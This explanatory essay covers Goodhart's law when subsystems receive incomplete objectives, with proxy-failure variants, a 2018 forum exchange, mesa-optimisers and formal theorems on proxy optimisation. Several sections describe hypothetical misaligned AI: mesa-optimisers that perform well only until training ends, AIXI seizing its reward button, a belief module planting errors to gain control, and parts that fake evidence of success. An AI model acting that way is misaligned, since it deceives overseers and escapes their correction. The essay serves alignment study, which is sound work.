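# Goodhart's law when a subsystem cannot be given the full objective

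## Goodhart's law, delegation to parts, and the 2018 dispute

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was thinking of central banks. Other writers have since applied the idea to schools, hospitals and scientific publishing, and to machine learning, where engineers train a system to score well on a number that stands in for what they want.

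Goodhart's law matters whenever someone or something delegates work, as a firm does to its departments or a computer program does to its components. The delegating agent has a *full objective*, which is everything it cares about in the outcome, whether or not it can put it all into words. The *subsystem*, the part or helper that does one piece of the work, usually receives a smaller goal. This *proxy* is a measure, an instruction or a reward. The *specification gap* is the part of the full objective that the proxy omits or distorts.

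In November 2018, two people on an internet forum disagreed, in one comment and one reply, about how serious the gap is and whether it gets worse when the subsystem is cleverer. One thought the problem was an ordinary part of engineering, while the other thought it was fundamental.

### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

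For a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In a later interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

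The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. Keith Hoskin had used nearly the same words a year earlier in a book chapter on accountability. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it omits two qualifications that matter in the dispute below. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, so some may hold, and he linked the collapse to pressure, which comes in degrees.

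Goodhart also noticed that a target affects the behaviour of the authority that sets it (the delegator) as well as the people under it. The authority often wants to show success, so it may change its own behaviour or ignore manipulation it sees.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law started as a joke about money supply, and it has to be made more precise before it can be applied to the parts of an agent. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a decision-maker who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts only states of the world where M reaches some threshold c. Raising c is a simple way to increase *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score well on its proxy.

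**Regressional** Goodhart requires only noise. If a coach picks a basketball team on height alone, the team will beat one drawn at random, because height correlates with ability, but the players' ability will be less exceptional than their height. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, so selecting the highest M favors both high G and positive error. If G and the error are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, candidates with an M of 3 have an average G of 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four, because selecting on M still raises G.

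A *Bayes estimate* corrects for this by combining the reading with what is already known about typical values of G. This pulls extreme readings back towards the ordinary, so the 3 above becomes 1.5, and the coach is no longer predictably disappointed. Often the coach still does not get a better team, since the proxy carries no more information than before, but sometimes the choice itself improves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a goal that varies by about 1 around zero and a reading that is always off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with even odds. A reading of 10.4 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.4, and a reading of −9.2 means 0.8. Choosing by Bayes estimate therefore gets the better option, even though its reading is lower.

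According to the same survey, the correction is very often intractable to calculate in the cases that interest people. It can also be trusted only if the true state of the world is among the possibilities the estimator considered.

**Extremal.** The relationship between proxy and goal may change far outside the range where anyone has observed it. In the height example, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. *New paper* (2018), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the four-part scheme, notes that he needed leg braces, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two sources. The assumed relationship may be a simplification that fits only the ordinary range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve, or a different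 process may produce the outcomes beyond some threshold. Either way, weak selection gives little or no warning, just as a coach who has only seen players between 1.8 and 2.1 metres has no data on players of 2.7 metres.

**Causal.** Rain and umbrellas go together, so someone who selects days with many umbrellas will get rainy days, but adding umbrellas changes the metric without changing the weather. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the person adding umbrellas sets the metric directly. They describe two other routes, in which the decision-maker intervenes on a common cause of the metric and the goal, or on a link in the causal chain between them. A causal failure can happen even if the decision-maker read the old data correctly, because the intervention changes the relationship between metric and goal.

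In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own aims responds to the choice of proxy. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill for the bounty, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

Goodhart returned to this mechanism almost fifty years later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated historical data, publishes it, and applies it to people who can alter their data at a cost. Suppose the rule gives weight β to a characteristic, and shifting that characteristic by *a* costs *ca*²/2. A person's net gain, β*a* − *ca*²/2, is largest when *a* = β/*c*, which makes the prediction too high by β²/*c*. With β = 2 and *c* =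 4, everyone shifts by 0.5 and every score rises by 1.

The statistician can correct this completely by subtracting 1 from every score, but must know the cost of manipulation to do so. People still alter their data, because anyone who stopped would score lower than the rest, so they bear the cost of manipulation and gain nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart mention related work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias entirely. An adversarial failure can therefore have an exact remedy if the statistician has a correct model of the adversary.

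Demski and Garrabrant argue that adversaries can arise inside a single agent, because a search over a large and rich enough space of candidates is bound to include some that carry out adversarial strategies, even though nobody put them there. They also rank the mechanisms roughly by how much optimisation power each needs to appear, with regressional needing the least, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial. If that ranking is right, someone who has only dealt with weak systems may have seen only the easier failures.

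### Why an agent has parts that aim at less than the whole

None of the four would arise if every part of an agent pursued the full objective directly. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent might not work that way. They start from the fact that thinking has no indivisible unit. Working out something new requires breaking the job into smaller computations, and intelligence has to come from parts that are not themselves intelligent. They then give three reasons why the parts may end up with different goals.

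One reason is that dividing a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. In their example, an agent that builds houses might set up a part to deal with the stairs. If that part scores plans only by their stairs, it could propose a magnificent staircase that leaves no room for the bedrooms. The agent needs a part that evaluates stairs only as parts of houses.

Giving the stair-building part the whole aim of building a good house would put a second house-builder inside the first, which makes the problem no smaller. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this difficulty under the heading of *pointers*. The subgoal has to refer back to the main goal without the part having to contain the main goal, and this is easy to get wrong. If the wider system judges a part by reports or predictions instead of by the thing that matters, the part has an incentive to "convince the wider system that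 I'm doing X" when the instruction was to do X. A part is useful because it works on less than the whole, so the gap in its specification is there by design, not through carelessness.

The remaining reason is *search*. Once the agent has divided the problem as far as it knows how, it must try things and keep what works. Machine-learning researchers already do this, because writing a program that finds a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system itself. If the problem is rich enough and the search strong enough, the search may produce something that is itself an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant call a "mesa-optimizer". Its aim had to be useful on the cases that the outer search checked, but it can differ from the outer search's aim in other cases. The aims can therefore go wrong both in the outer search and in the optimiser it finds.

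They worry mainly about subsystems that nobody designed. For parts that humans design entirely, or subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, they think alignment "might not be that difficult", provided the designer knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate goals robustly. In this respect they partly agree with the engineer's view.

### The exchange of November 2018

An earlier version of this material appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 6 November 2018 as *Subsystem Alignment* by abramdemski (Demski's username) and Garrabrant (2018). David Manheim, the co-author of the four-part scheme, commented with two examples of what can happen when a part pursues only knowledge. A self-driving car may have no data on whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour is somewhat bad or very bad, but it should not gather data to find out. A medical AI should not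 keep trying an uncertain treatment on patients just to learn its effects. Knowledge is a good subgoal in both cases, but pursuing it alone ignores everything else that the car's owner or the patient cares about.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubted that subgoals have to work in this unbounded way. When he writes a post, he just tries to make it good, without thinking about how it serves his larger goals, yet he does not recheck every word or compress every sentence. He suggested that subgoals may come with limits on time, available actions, or how unusual a strategy may be. A part with a narrow aim would be much less worrying with such limits than without them.

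The commenter nostalgebraist, who built machine-learning models for a living, made a stronger version of the practical case. They asked whether "subsystem alignment" covers every Goodhart problem in the design of agents, or only those that arise when the subsystems are intelligent enough. The answer matters because the wider class includes problems that engineers already face and, in many real cases, handle satisfactorily "without needing any philosophical advances". At work, nostalgebraist worried about overfitting (a model that learns the quirks of its training data) and about mismatches between the number a model minimises in training and the true goal, but it was usually easy to put a bound on how much trouble these could cause.

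The bound comes from the *output channel*, the set of ways a subsystem can affect anything outside itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare search to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who want many other things. Nostalgebraist objects that humans live in a messy physical world with porous boundaries. An ordinary model can only control its output, and an engineer can restrict that output from outside. People in AI safety call this "boxing", confining an AI so that it can act only through a narrow channel. In nostalgebraist's case, the boxed system was so dumb that the arrangement was clearly safe.

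If the boxed system were intelligent, the familiar worries about a boxed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better) might return. Nostalgebraist grants this, but does not think they obviously carry over to a subsystem, because its designer has more control over what its output can influence and the task may need very little input. One of nostalgebraist's own models only chose which of a set of items to show to a user. Nostalgebraist says that if a "literal superhuman AGI" replaced it, with the same output channel, "not much could go wrong". Nostalgebraist acknowledges that nobody would build this, but the example separates how clever a part is from how much it can do.

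The claim is only that a subsystem's job is *sometimes* too simple for boxing to fail, and that *maybe* this is enough. The specification gap remains. The model still chooses items by an imperfect proxy, and the engineer relies on the narrow channel to keep the consequences small. Choosing what people see may not be such a narrow channel, and the record of deployed ranking systems can help settle that question.

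Manheim's reply starts from the discussion's premise that the agent cannot pass the full objective to the subsystem. He argues that the subsystem therefore cannot have a fully well-defined goal, whether it is "really smart or really dumb", and that "it's a fundamental problem if you can't tell the subsystem enough to solve it".

He also disputes that practical engineering copes with most Goodhart-like problems. This part of the reply goes through the mechanisms one by one:

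- For the regressional kind he accepts that a solution exists, namely the Bayes estimate, "but only once the goal is well-defined".
- Bad models and causal mistakes do not go away until somebody has the correct model.
- Adversarial failure is "much worse than that".
- There are mitigations for the cases other than the regressional one, and they have drawbacks of their own.

The condition on the regressional kind considerably limits the concession, because a Bayes estimate needs a quantity to estimate. The coach can shrink a forecast of ability because ability on the court exists and there are past players to check the forecast against. A stair-building part that knows nothing about bedrooms has no such quantity to estimate, unless someone tells it that the house matters or it works this out for itself.

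Manheim does not say which mitigations he has in mind, but one that Demski and Garrabrant discuss for extremal failure shows the sort of drawback involved. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, on which the proxy's average error is below some limit *c*, keeps the top-scoring fraction *f*, and picks from those at random instead of taking the best-scoring action. The expected overestimate can then be at most *c*/*f*, since in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction that was kept. With an average error of 0.01, keeping the top tenth limits the overestimate to 0.1, and keeping the top hundredth limits it to 1. This guarantee does not require a full statement of the goal, but somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and know *c*. Reducing *f* will also seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

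In the same thread, a commenter called bfinn suggested looking at companies, where shareholders have to align managers and managers have to align their staff. Manheim replied that economic models of delegation assume someone can formalise the goal as a good metric, which is the assumption in doubt, and that nobody has good answers to the complexity of management.

Nostalgebraist and Manheim are partly talking about different things. Nostalgebraist mostly asks how much damage a badly specified part can do, while Manheim asks whether the part's goal is well specified at all. A part that can do almost nothing may do no harm even if its goal is hopelessly incomplete, and a part with enough power could do great harm through a small omission from its goal. Neither comment contains any data beyond nostalgebraist's experience at work, so the disagreement comes down to two questions that other evidence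 has to settle.

For nostalgebraist to be right, engineers must be able to solve the problem case by case. They would look at a particular part's task and output channel, then either tell the part enough about the goal or limit what it can do, without first having a general theory of how to convey goals. If these fixes kept failing once the parts did more valuable work, that would be evidence against this view, since valuable work tends to need a wider channel.

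Manheim's premise guarantees a gap between the subsystem's objective and the full one at every level of intelligence, but the harm from that gap may vary with intelligence. Intelligence is hard to measure, so most of the evidence concerns *capability*, how well a system can find and carry out plans. Greater capability might make the gap more harmful, because a stronger search reaches extreme and adversarial cases that a weaker one never finds. It might instead make the gap less harmful, if a capable part can work out what its instructions omit and then acts on it.

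## Conceptual analysis: does the subsystem's intelligence matter?

Manheim's reply to nostalgebraist contains an argument that he did not set out in full. With the missing steps added, it runs like this:

1. The agent cannot pass its full objective to the subsystem.
2. The subsystem pursues the goal it receives.
3. Whatever the subsystem does not receive cannot guide it.
4. So what the subsystem pursues differs from what the agent wants, however smart or dumb the subsystem is.

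In the thread under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Manheim states only the opening assumption and the conclusion. Intelligence doesn't appear in any step of the argument, so he can say that it makes no difference. But a premise can depend on intelligence even if it isn't named there. Perhaps a smarter subsystem can receive more of the objective, pursue something other than the goal it received, or learn from sources the agent never thought about. If so, the argument might work for dumb subsystems and fail for smart ones.

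### Why an agent might not pass on everything it wants

Sometimes passing on the goal is easy. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, gives examples. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. If a government wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of whether it is succeeding. Central banks have mostly given up on intermediate targets like the money supply and now target inflation itself. The essay's lesson from Goodhart's law is to target what you care about instead of something you believe is related to it.

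Even in these cases, the target leaves out part of the full objective. The thermostat's owner also cares about the heating bill, and the government presumably wants to eliminate smallpox without imprisoning everyone who has a rash. These omissions do little harm because a thermostat can only switch the heating on and off, and health workers already know not to imprison people. The examples therefore show that a target can be good enough without being complete.

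There are at least four reasons why an agent might pass on less than its full objective, and the subsystem's intelligence affects them differently.

The agent may not know the objective, like the decision-maker in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives an example from science. A journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but this information does not exist yet, so a university that hires people on their publication records cannot use it either. If the agent does not know the objective, it cannot give it to even a smarter subsystem, although a smarter subsystem might help the agent find out what the objective is.

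Or the agent may recognise what it wants when it sees it, but be unable to write it down. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes this as a dilemma about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how good it is. A broad utility function responds to so many features of the world that it might plausibly capture someone's values, but nobody can write it out and use it. A narrow one, such as the amount of money earned, is easy to write down but misses most of what people care about. Neth also notes that a proxy may include every relevant feature but weigh them wrongly, or may track some other feature that merely correlates with the one that matters.

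The LessWrong post *Don't want Goodhart?* argues that people exaggerate this difficulty. Staff who are paid for each car they sell will sell cars at a loss, so their employer should have rewarded profit as well. A café that wants its burgers to taste good as well as look good in photographs should include taste in the objective. The author recommends replacing the word "good" with the variables it stands for, and brainstorming failures in advance to find the variables whose inclusion would prevent them.

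This is sensible advice, and it probably describes how many practical fixes happen, but one reply to the post explains why it has limits. People have been trying to unpack the word "good" for thousands of years. Even when they agree on variables 1 to 9, variable 184 may surprise them by interacting with variables 125 and 4437, which nobody had noticed because they rarely matter. The reply adds that even temperature, a much simpler idea, took centuries to get from "how hot is it?" to a physical definition. Naming a variable also doesn't make it measurable. The café can write "taste" into its formula, but a program that only sees photographs cannot measure it.

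Brainstorming also gets harder as the subsystem gets smarter, because the employer has to think of each failure before the subsystem finds it.

Limited resources are another reason. Braganza points out that a standardised test can contain only so many questions and a journal can ask only so many reviewers, which limits how much information the proxy can carry. A knowledgeable recipient helps a lot here. An experienced carpenter will take the short message "stairs for an elderly couple" to mean shallow steps and a solid handrail, while a program with information only about wood and angles would need those details specified.

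The remaining reason, which Demski and Garrabrant emphasise, is that a part has to work on a smaller problem to be useful. This would apply even to an agent that knew its objective perfectly and could send it without using any resources. They contrast subsystems with successors, agents built to take over from the original. A successor ought to learn its maker's values, but they think this "would not make any sense" for a subsystem, because a subsystem needs to be smaller.

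An agent strictly cannot give a subsystem its full objective when the agent does not know that objective itself. If the difficulty is in writing the objective down or sending it, a more capable subsystem may infer more of it from the same message. If the subsystem has to be small, the agent is choosing to withhold the objective, and might choose differently if the subsystem could hold more of it without slowing down.

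### Whether there is a full objective to pass

All of this assumes that the agent has a full objective. Nostalgebraist later questioned this assumption in an essay about what they called the recursive form of Goodhart's law. Kaj_Sotala (2020) shared the essay on LessWrong in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, and Manheim and Demski both joined the discussion there.

The essay starts with how hard it is to explain why Goodhart's law is bad to someone who doesn't already agree. The explanation eventually has to be that the results are worse, but judging results requires a standard, and any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own. Using a formal example means already accepting one true target, such as money in an example where Alice's cautious rule of thumb wins more of it than Bob's attempt to calculate the best action.

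Brendan Long, a commenter, thought the essay skipped a step. As he understood it, Goodhart's law is about the difficulty of finding a measurable target that matches the true goal, and the true goal can exist despite that difficulty. If he gave money to a COVID-19 charity that aims to reduce official case numbers, the charity could bribe people not to report cases. His true goal, fewer real cases by methods his brain would approve of, would still be well defined even though he can't measure it.

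Kaj_Sotala replied that having fewer cases is probably a means to another goal, such as preventing deaths or helping society. Someone who keeps asking what each goal is for will likely reach one that is no longer well defined. Demski made a similar point, saying that when people write down a "true goal" next to a "proxy", they have probably written down two proxies, one better than the other. He also admitted that nostalgebraist had not given an argument that would convince a doubter.

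Manheim's comments in this thread complicate his position from 2018. He doubts that individuals have coherent goals, and he is certain that groups do not. For groups he cites Arrow's theorem, which implies that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. His example for individuals is a child in a sweet shop with one dollar who wants everything. No rule for choosing will make the child happy, and Manheim thinks the trouble "isn't really Goodhart", because the child has not decided what it wants. Another commenter, Dagon, is not sure that anyone could tell an incoherent goal from one that is too complicated to understand. Manheim answers that a complicated goal fitted to incoherent behaviour would not predict anything.

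The psychologist Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, goes further and rejects the practice of calling proxies successes or failures. He argues that a proxy is usually an impossible translation of an abstract goal with several meanings into a concrete measure that supposedly has only one.

If these doubts are correct, Manheim's opening premise is badly worded, since there may be no complete objective for the agent to withhold. 

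But a builder who cannot define a good house may still know that it needs bedrooms, and this partial knowledge is enough for Manheim's argument. It works as long as the agent would object to some things the part might do, and the part's instructions don't rule those things out.

An unfinished objective limits what intelligence can achieve, because even a brilliant subsystem cannot infer a preference that the agent has not formed yet and would have to keep asking. Demski similarly said in the thread that there is nothing wrong with writing down a function that roughly represents your preferences, but that keeping it after your preferences have changed creates a risk much like that of Goodhart's law.

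### Giving the part the whole goal, or less than the whole

Even an agent with a clear objective faces the stair-builder dilemma. A part given the whole goal becomes a second copy of the agent, but a part given only some of the goal may aim only to convince the agent that it did the job.

A subsystem with a narrow goal can do great damage. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make even more.

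The danger of making a second copy seems smaller if the subsystem can hold the whole goal without consulting it at every step. Rohin Shah suggested in the 2018 thread that he may work this way when he writes a post, checking a strategy against his larger goals only when the strategy is new to him. A stair-builder could likewise think about stairs most of the time and about the house when a plan looked unusual. It would need enough intelligence to recognise an unusual plan, so a smarter subsystem might be easier to delegate to in this respect.

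A subsystem that aims to convince the agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more intelligent. A simple program with no model of its judge can find a flaw in the judging only by chance, whereas a subsystem that understands the judge can search for one. The danger depends on the subsystem's ability relative to that of whoever checks its work. Demski and Garrabrant want designs to have *robustness to relative scale*, meaning that the designs don't rely on their subsystems being similarly powerful. They mention generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because the networks no longer have a useful signal to learn from.

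Better judging can make a subsystem harder to fool. Demski and Garrabrant describe a toy agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to track how well it is doing, so the second part may try to fool the first. Shah objected that the design's bigger flaw is that the belief-forming part can't see what the agent is doing. If it could, it would more easily distinguish real success from faked evidence.

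Demski and Garrabrant also discuss a proposal by Daniel Dewey. An agent that wants a high number from a box that scores outcomes has a reason to tamper with the box. Dewey's agent instead uses the current box to score the expected outcome of each plan before acting, so a plan to tamper with the box gets a poor score. This removes one reason to cheat, but somebody still has to put the right scoring rule into the box.

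### Parts whose goals nobody wrote

Manheim's argument assumes that the subsystem pursues the goal it receives. This is reasonable for a designed subsystem but may be false for one found by search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies Demski and Garrabrant's idea of a mesa-optimiser to machine learning. The outer search, or *base optimiser*, is the learning algorithm, which looks for model parameters that score well on an objective function chosen by engineers. A neural network found by this search is a mesa-optimiser if it also searches through possible plans. *Inner alignment* is the problem of working out what the mesa-optimiser's objective will be and how to align it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system does not count as an optimiser merely because its behaviour maximises something.

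In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the base optimiser's goal is to get pizza, and the mesa-optimiser's goal is to knead dough and chop ingredients. The mesa-optimiser has to simplify the problem somehow, since repeating the original search would be pointless, and kneading is an easier goal to pursue than pizza. The two goals lead to different actions when conditions change, for instance if there is plenty of dough but no oven. Some change between training and use is unavoidable, and a capable mesa-optimiser may detect a slight difference and exploit it for its own objective.

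This makes the problem worse than Manheim's premises imply, because the agent could give the search a perfect objective and still get a part that pursues something else. It also makes intelligence more relevant. A part must be able to search through plans to be a mesa-optimiser, and a sufficiently capable one might become aware of the base optimiser and perform well only so that the search keeps it, while watching for signs that training is over.

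Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why testing might not catch this. Suppose you need a program that only ever prints 1, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can run programs but can't understand their code. Some programs of length *L* print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(*L*) be the longest wait before a 0 among these programs. To be certain about an arbitrary program of length *L*, you would have to watch it print 1 about BB(*L*) times. But BB(*L*) grows faster than any computable function, so the test soon becomes impractically long.

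Averaging over programs doesn't help much, because the number of programs grows exponentially with *L*, and BB(*L*) divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function. However, this argument concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, and doesn't estimate how often real training produces a subsystem that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that a powerful enough search for good stairs may produce something that cares about stairs, even if the designer searches for stairs directly to avoid creating such a thing. Nostalgebraist's remedy of restricting the output channel has an advantage here, since an engineer can restrict what a part does without knowing what it is trying to do.

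### What a part can work out for itself

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only what the subsystem receives can guide it. A carpenter told to build stairs will not normally block the bedroom door with them, even if nobody mentioned the door.

Manheim could reply that the carpenter did receive this information, through years of living in houses, but that changes the meaning of "receive". The carpenter is a counterexample if the word covers only the instruction. If it covers everything the carpenter has ever learned, the step is true, but it is much less clear that the agent can't get its objective across, because the subsystem may already have learned most of it elsewhere. The argument is sound for a subsystem that has no other way to get the missing information. How many real subsystems are like that is an empirical question, and the answer probably changes as subsystems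 become more knowledgeable.

Knowing the objective is different from *adoption*, which means acting on it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In their example, AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. AIXI may well work this out, but it can get even more reward by taking control of the button. Greater intelligence makes both easier.

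A subsystem told to pursue "whatever humans want" must still identify humans correctly and leave their wants unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy human preferences could have a reason to hand it out, since those preferences would be easy to satisfy. More intelligence would not fix this problem, because the agent already understands people well.

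### Three claims about intelligence

Manheim wrote that the problem does not depend on how smart the subsystem is. This could mean that a gap between the subsystem's objective and the agent's exists at every level of intelligence, that the gap does equal harm at every level, or that no subsystem can close it by inferring the rest of the objective. His argument supports the first reading, at least for subsystems that have to work with less than the agent cares about. Whether a subsystem can infer the rest depends on what it knows and how well it reasons, and it must also adopt what it infers. Harm has to be assessed separately, because the same gap can be harmless or disastrous.

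In an example from Neth, you care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, so the value of the world is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> can be at most 20. The best option is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If a subsystem has a proxy that counts only happiness and pushes *x* as far as possible, it ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of 4.25. Whether this is bad depends on where you started. From 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but from 3 of each, it falls from 6 to 4.25.

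The strength of the search also matters, even when the proxy and its omission stay the same. Starting from *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, a weak optimiser that only uses up the spare resources can raise *x* to about 3.58 without reducing *y* (beauty). The total is then about 6.58, which is almost perfect. A stronger optimiser goes on to sacrifice all the beauty and ends with a total of 4.25.

In another of Neth's examples, no amount of optimisation does any harm. The full objective is *x* + 2*y*, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only *y*. If neither quantity can be negative, maximising the proxy gives *y* = 5 and *x* = 0, which also maximises the full objective. A commenter called betulaster described a practical version of this in the 2020 thread. He had confessed to a professor that he studied past exams instead of the subject. The professor was not worried, and said that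 anyone clever enough to cheat successfully in a well-designed exam could have passed it fairly.

Proxy failure does not always require a clever subsystem. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case of deliberate gaming. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Residents cut off tails and left the rats alive, perhaps to breed, and some started farming them. The paper finds the same pattern in embryos, which have no intentions. If a parent favours embryos with a strong chemical signal, as a proxy for healthy offspring, selection pushes towards embryos that produce the signal regardless of their health. John and colleagues add that such pressure makes the proxy diverge from the goal only when nothing in the system counterbalances it, and that the failure is often partial.

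This gives Manheim some support, since a dumb part can still fail badly if something else searches hard on its behalf. But it also means harm depends on optimisation pressure, whatever its source. Demski and Garrabrant's ranking of the four mechanisms by optimisation power implies the same, so making a part more capable without changing its goal can introduce new kinds of failure.

In the 2018 thread, a commenter asked how the part of an agent that forms beliefs could ever be too strong, and Garrabrant gave an example. Suppose this part's goal is to make its map of the world match the territory. If it is weak, this just produces accurate beliefs. If it is superintelligent, it might put small errors in the map to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, and use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying anything surprising. Garrabrant called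 this scenario "pretty unrealistic" and expected a failure in some more random direction. Still, the example shows how a goal that is harmless in a weak subsystem can be dangerous in a strong one.

Shah's proposed limits on subgoals might prevent all of this. A subsystem with an hour to work, a short list of permitted actions and a preference for normal strategies will probably not destroy anything surprising, even if its goal doesn't rule that out. The goal still omits part of the full objective, but the subsystem stops long before the omission matters. This is a strong objection to the idea that every narrow goal leads to extreme behaviour, and nobody in the thread answered it directly.

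Whoever sets a subsystem's limits has to know which actions are safe, which takes some knowledge of the full objective, although far less than a complete description. Limits can also make the subsystem less effective, because one that uses only normal strategies won't find a better abnormal one. The limits may not last. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer, which limits how hard it optimises, has no special reason to preserve that limit when it improves itself or builds new agents. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as the subsystem gets smarter. A one-hour limit would stop a program that needs a week to find a loophole, but not one that needs a minute.

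## Proofs that an incomplete objective fails

In the happiness-and-beauty example, a strong optimiser with an incomplete proxy ended up with no beauty at all. One example with convenient numbers doesn't show how general the effect is, and since 2020 several groups have tried to settle that question with proofs. A proof must also state all its assumptions, so anyone can check whether a particular subsystem meets them.

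### A proxy that names only some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and must act through a robot, which can stand for any subsystem. The person's utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Attributes require limited resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

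The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The eventual drop occurs whichever two attributes the proxy contains. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system finishes with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. Five of each attribute would have given 20.

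The paper's simplest theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state isn't necessarily bad; that depends on how much the missing attributes matter. The robot may also stop long before reaching it. Suppose four attributes, none of which can be negative, share 4 units of resources. True utility is the sum of their square roots, but the proxy counts only the square roots of the first two.

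| State of the four attributes | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 (start) | 1.41 | 3.86 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.45 | 3.86 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.76 | 3.39 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

A weak optimiser that stops at the second row leaves the person better off than at the start, and one that stops at the third row leaves them no worse off. A strong optimiser continues to the last row and leaves them much worse off. The final step has the worst trade-off, since it raises the proxy by 0.07 and lowers true utility by 0.56.

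As the robot moves resources, the *sensitivity* of each attribute changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the change in utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute. At the start, it is 0.71 for the two attributes in the proxy and 0.41 for the other two, so moving resources towards the proxy attributes raises utility. At (1, 1, 1, 1) all four sensitivities are 0.5. After that, the robot keeps taking resources from the other two attributes, where they would add more utility.

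### How bad it can get

The loss in the square-root example can't exceed 1.04, because the attributes can't fall below zero. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is about losses without limit.

The result requires a condition on utility and resources together. For every level of utility *u*, the set of affordable states that are at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than *u*. Under this condition, no incomplete proxy is safe. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up at or below it if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

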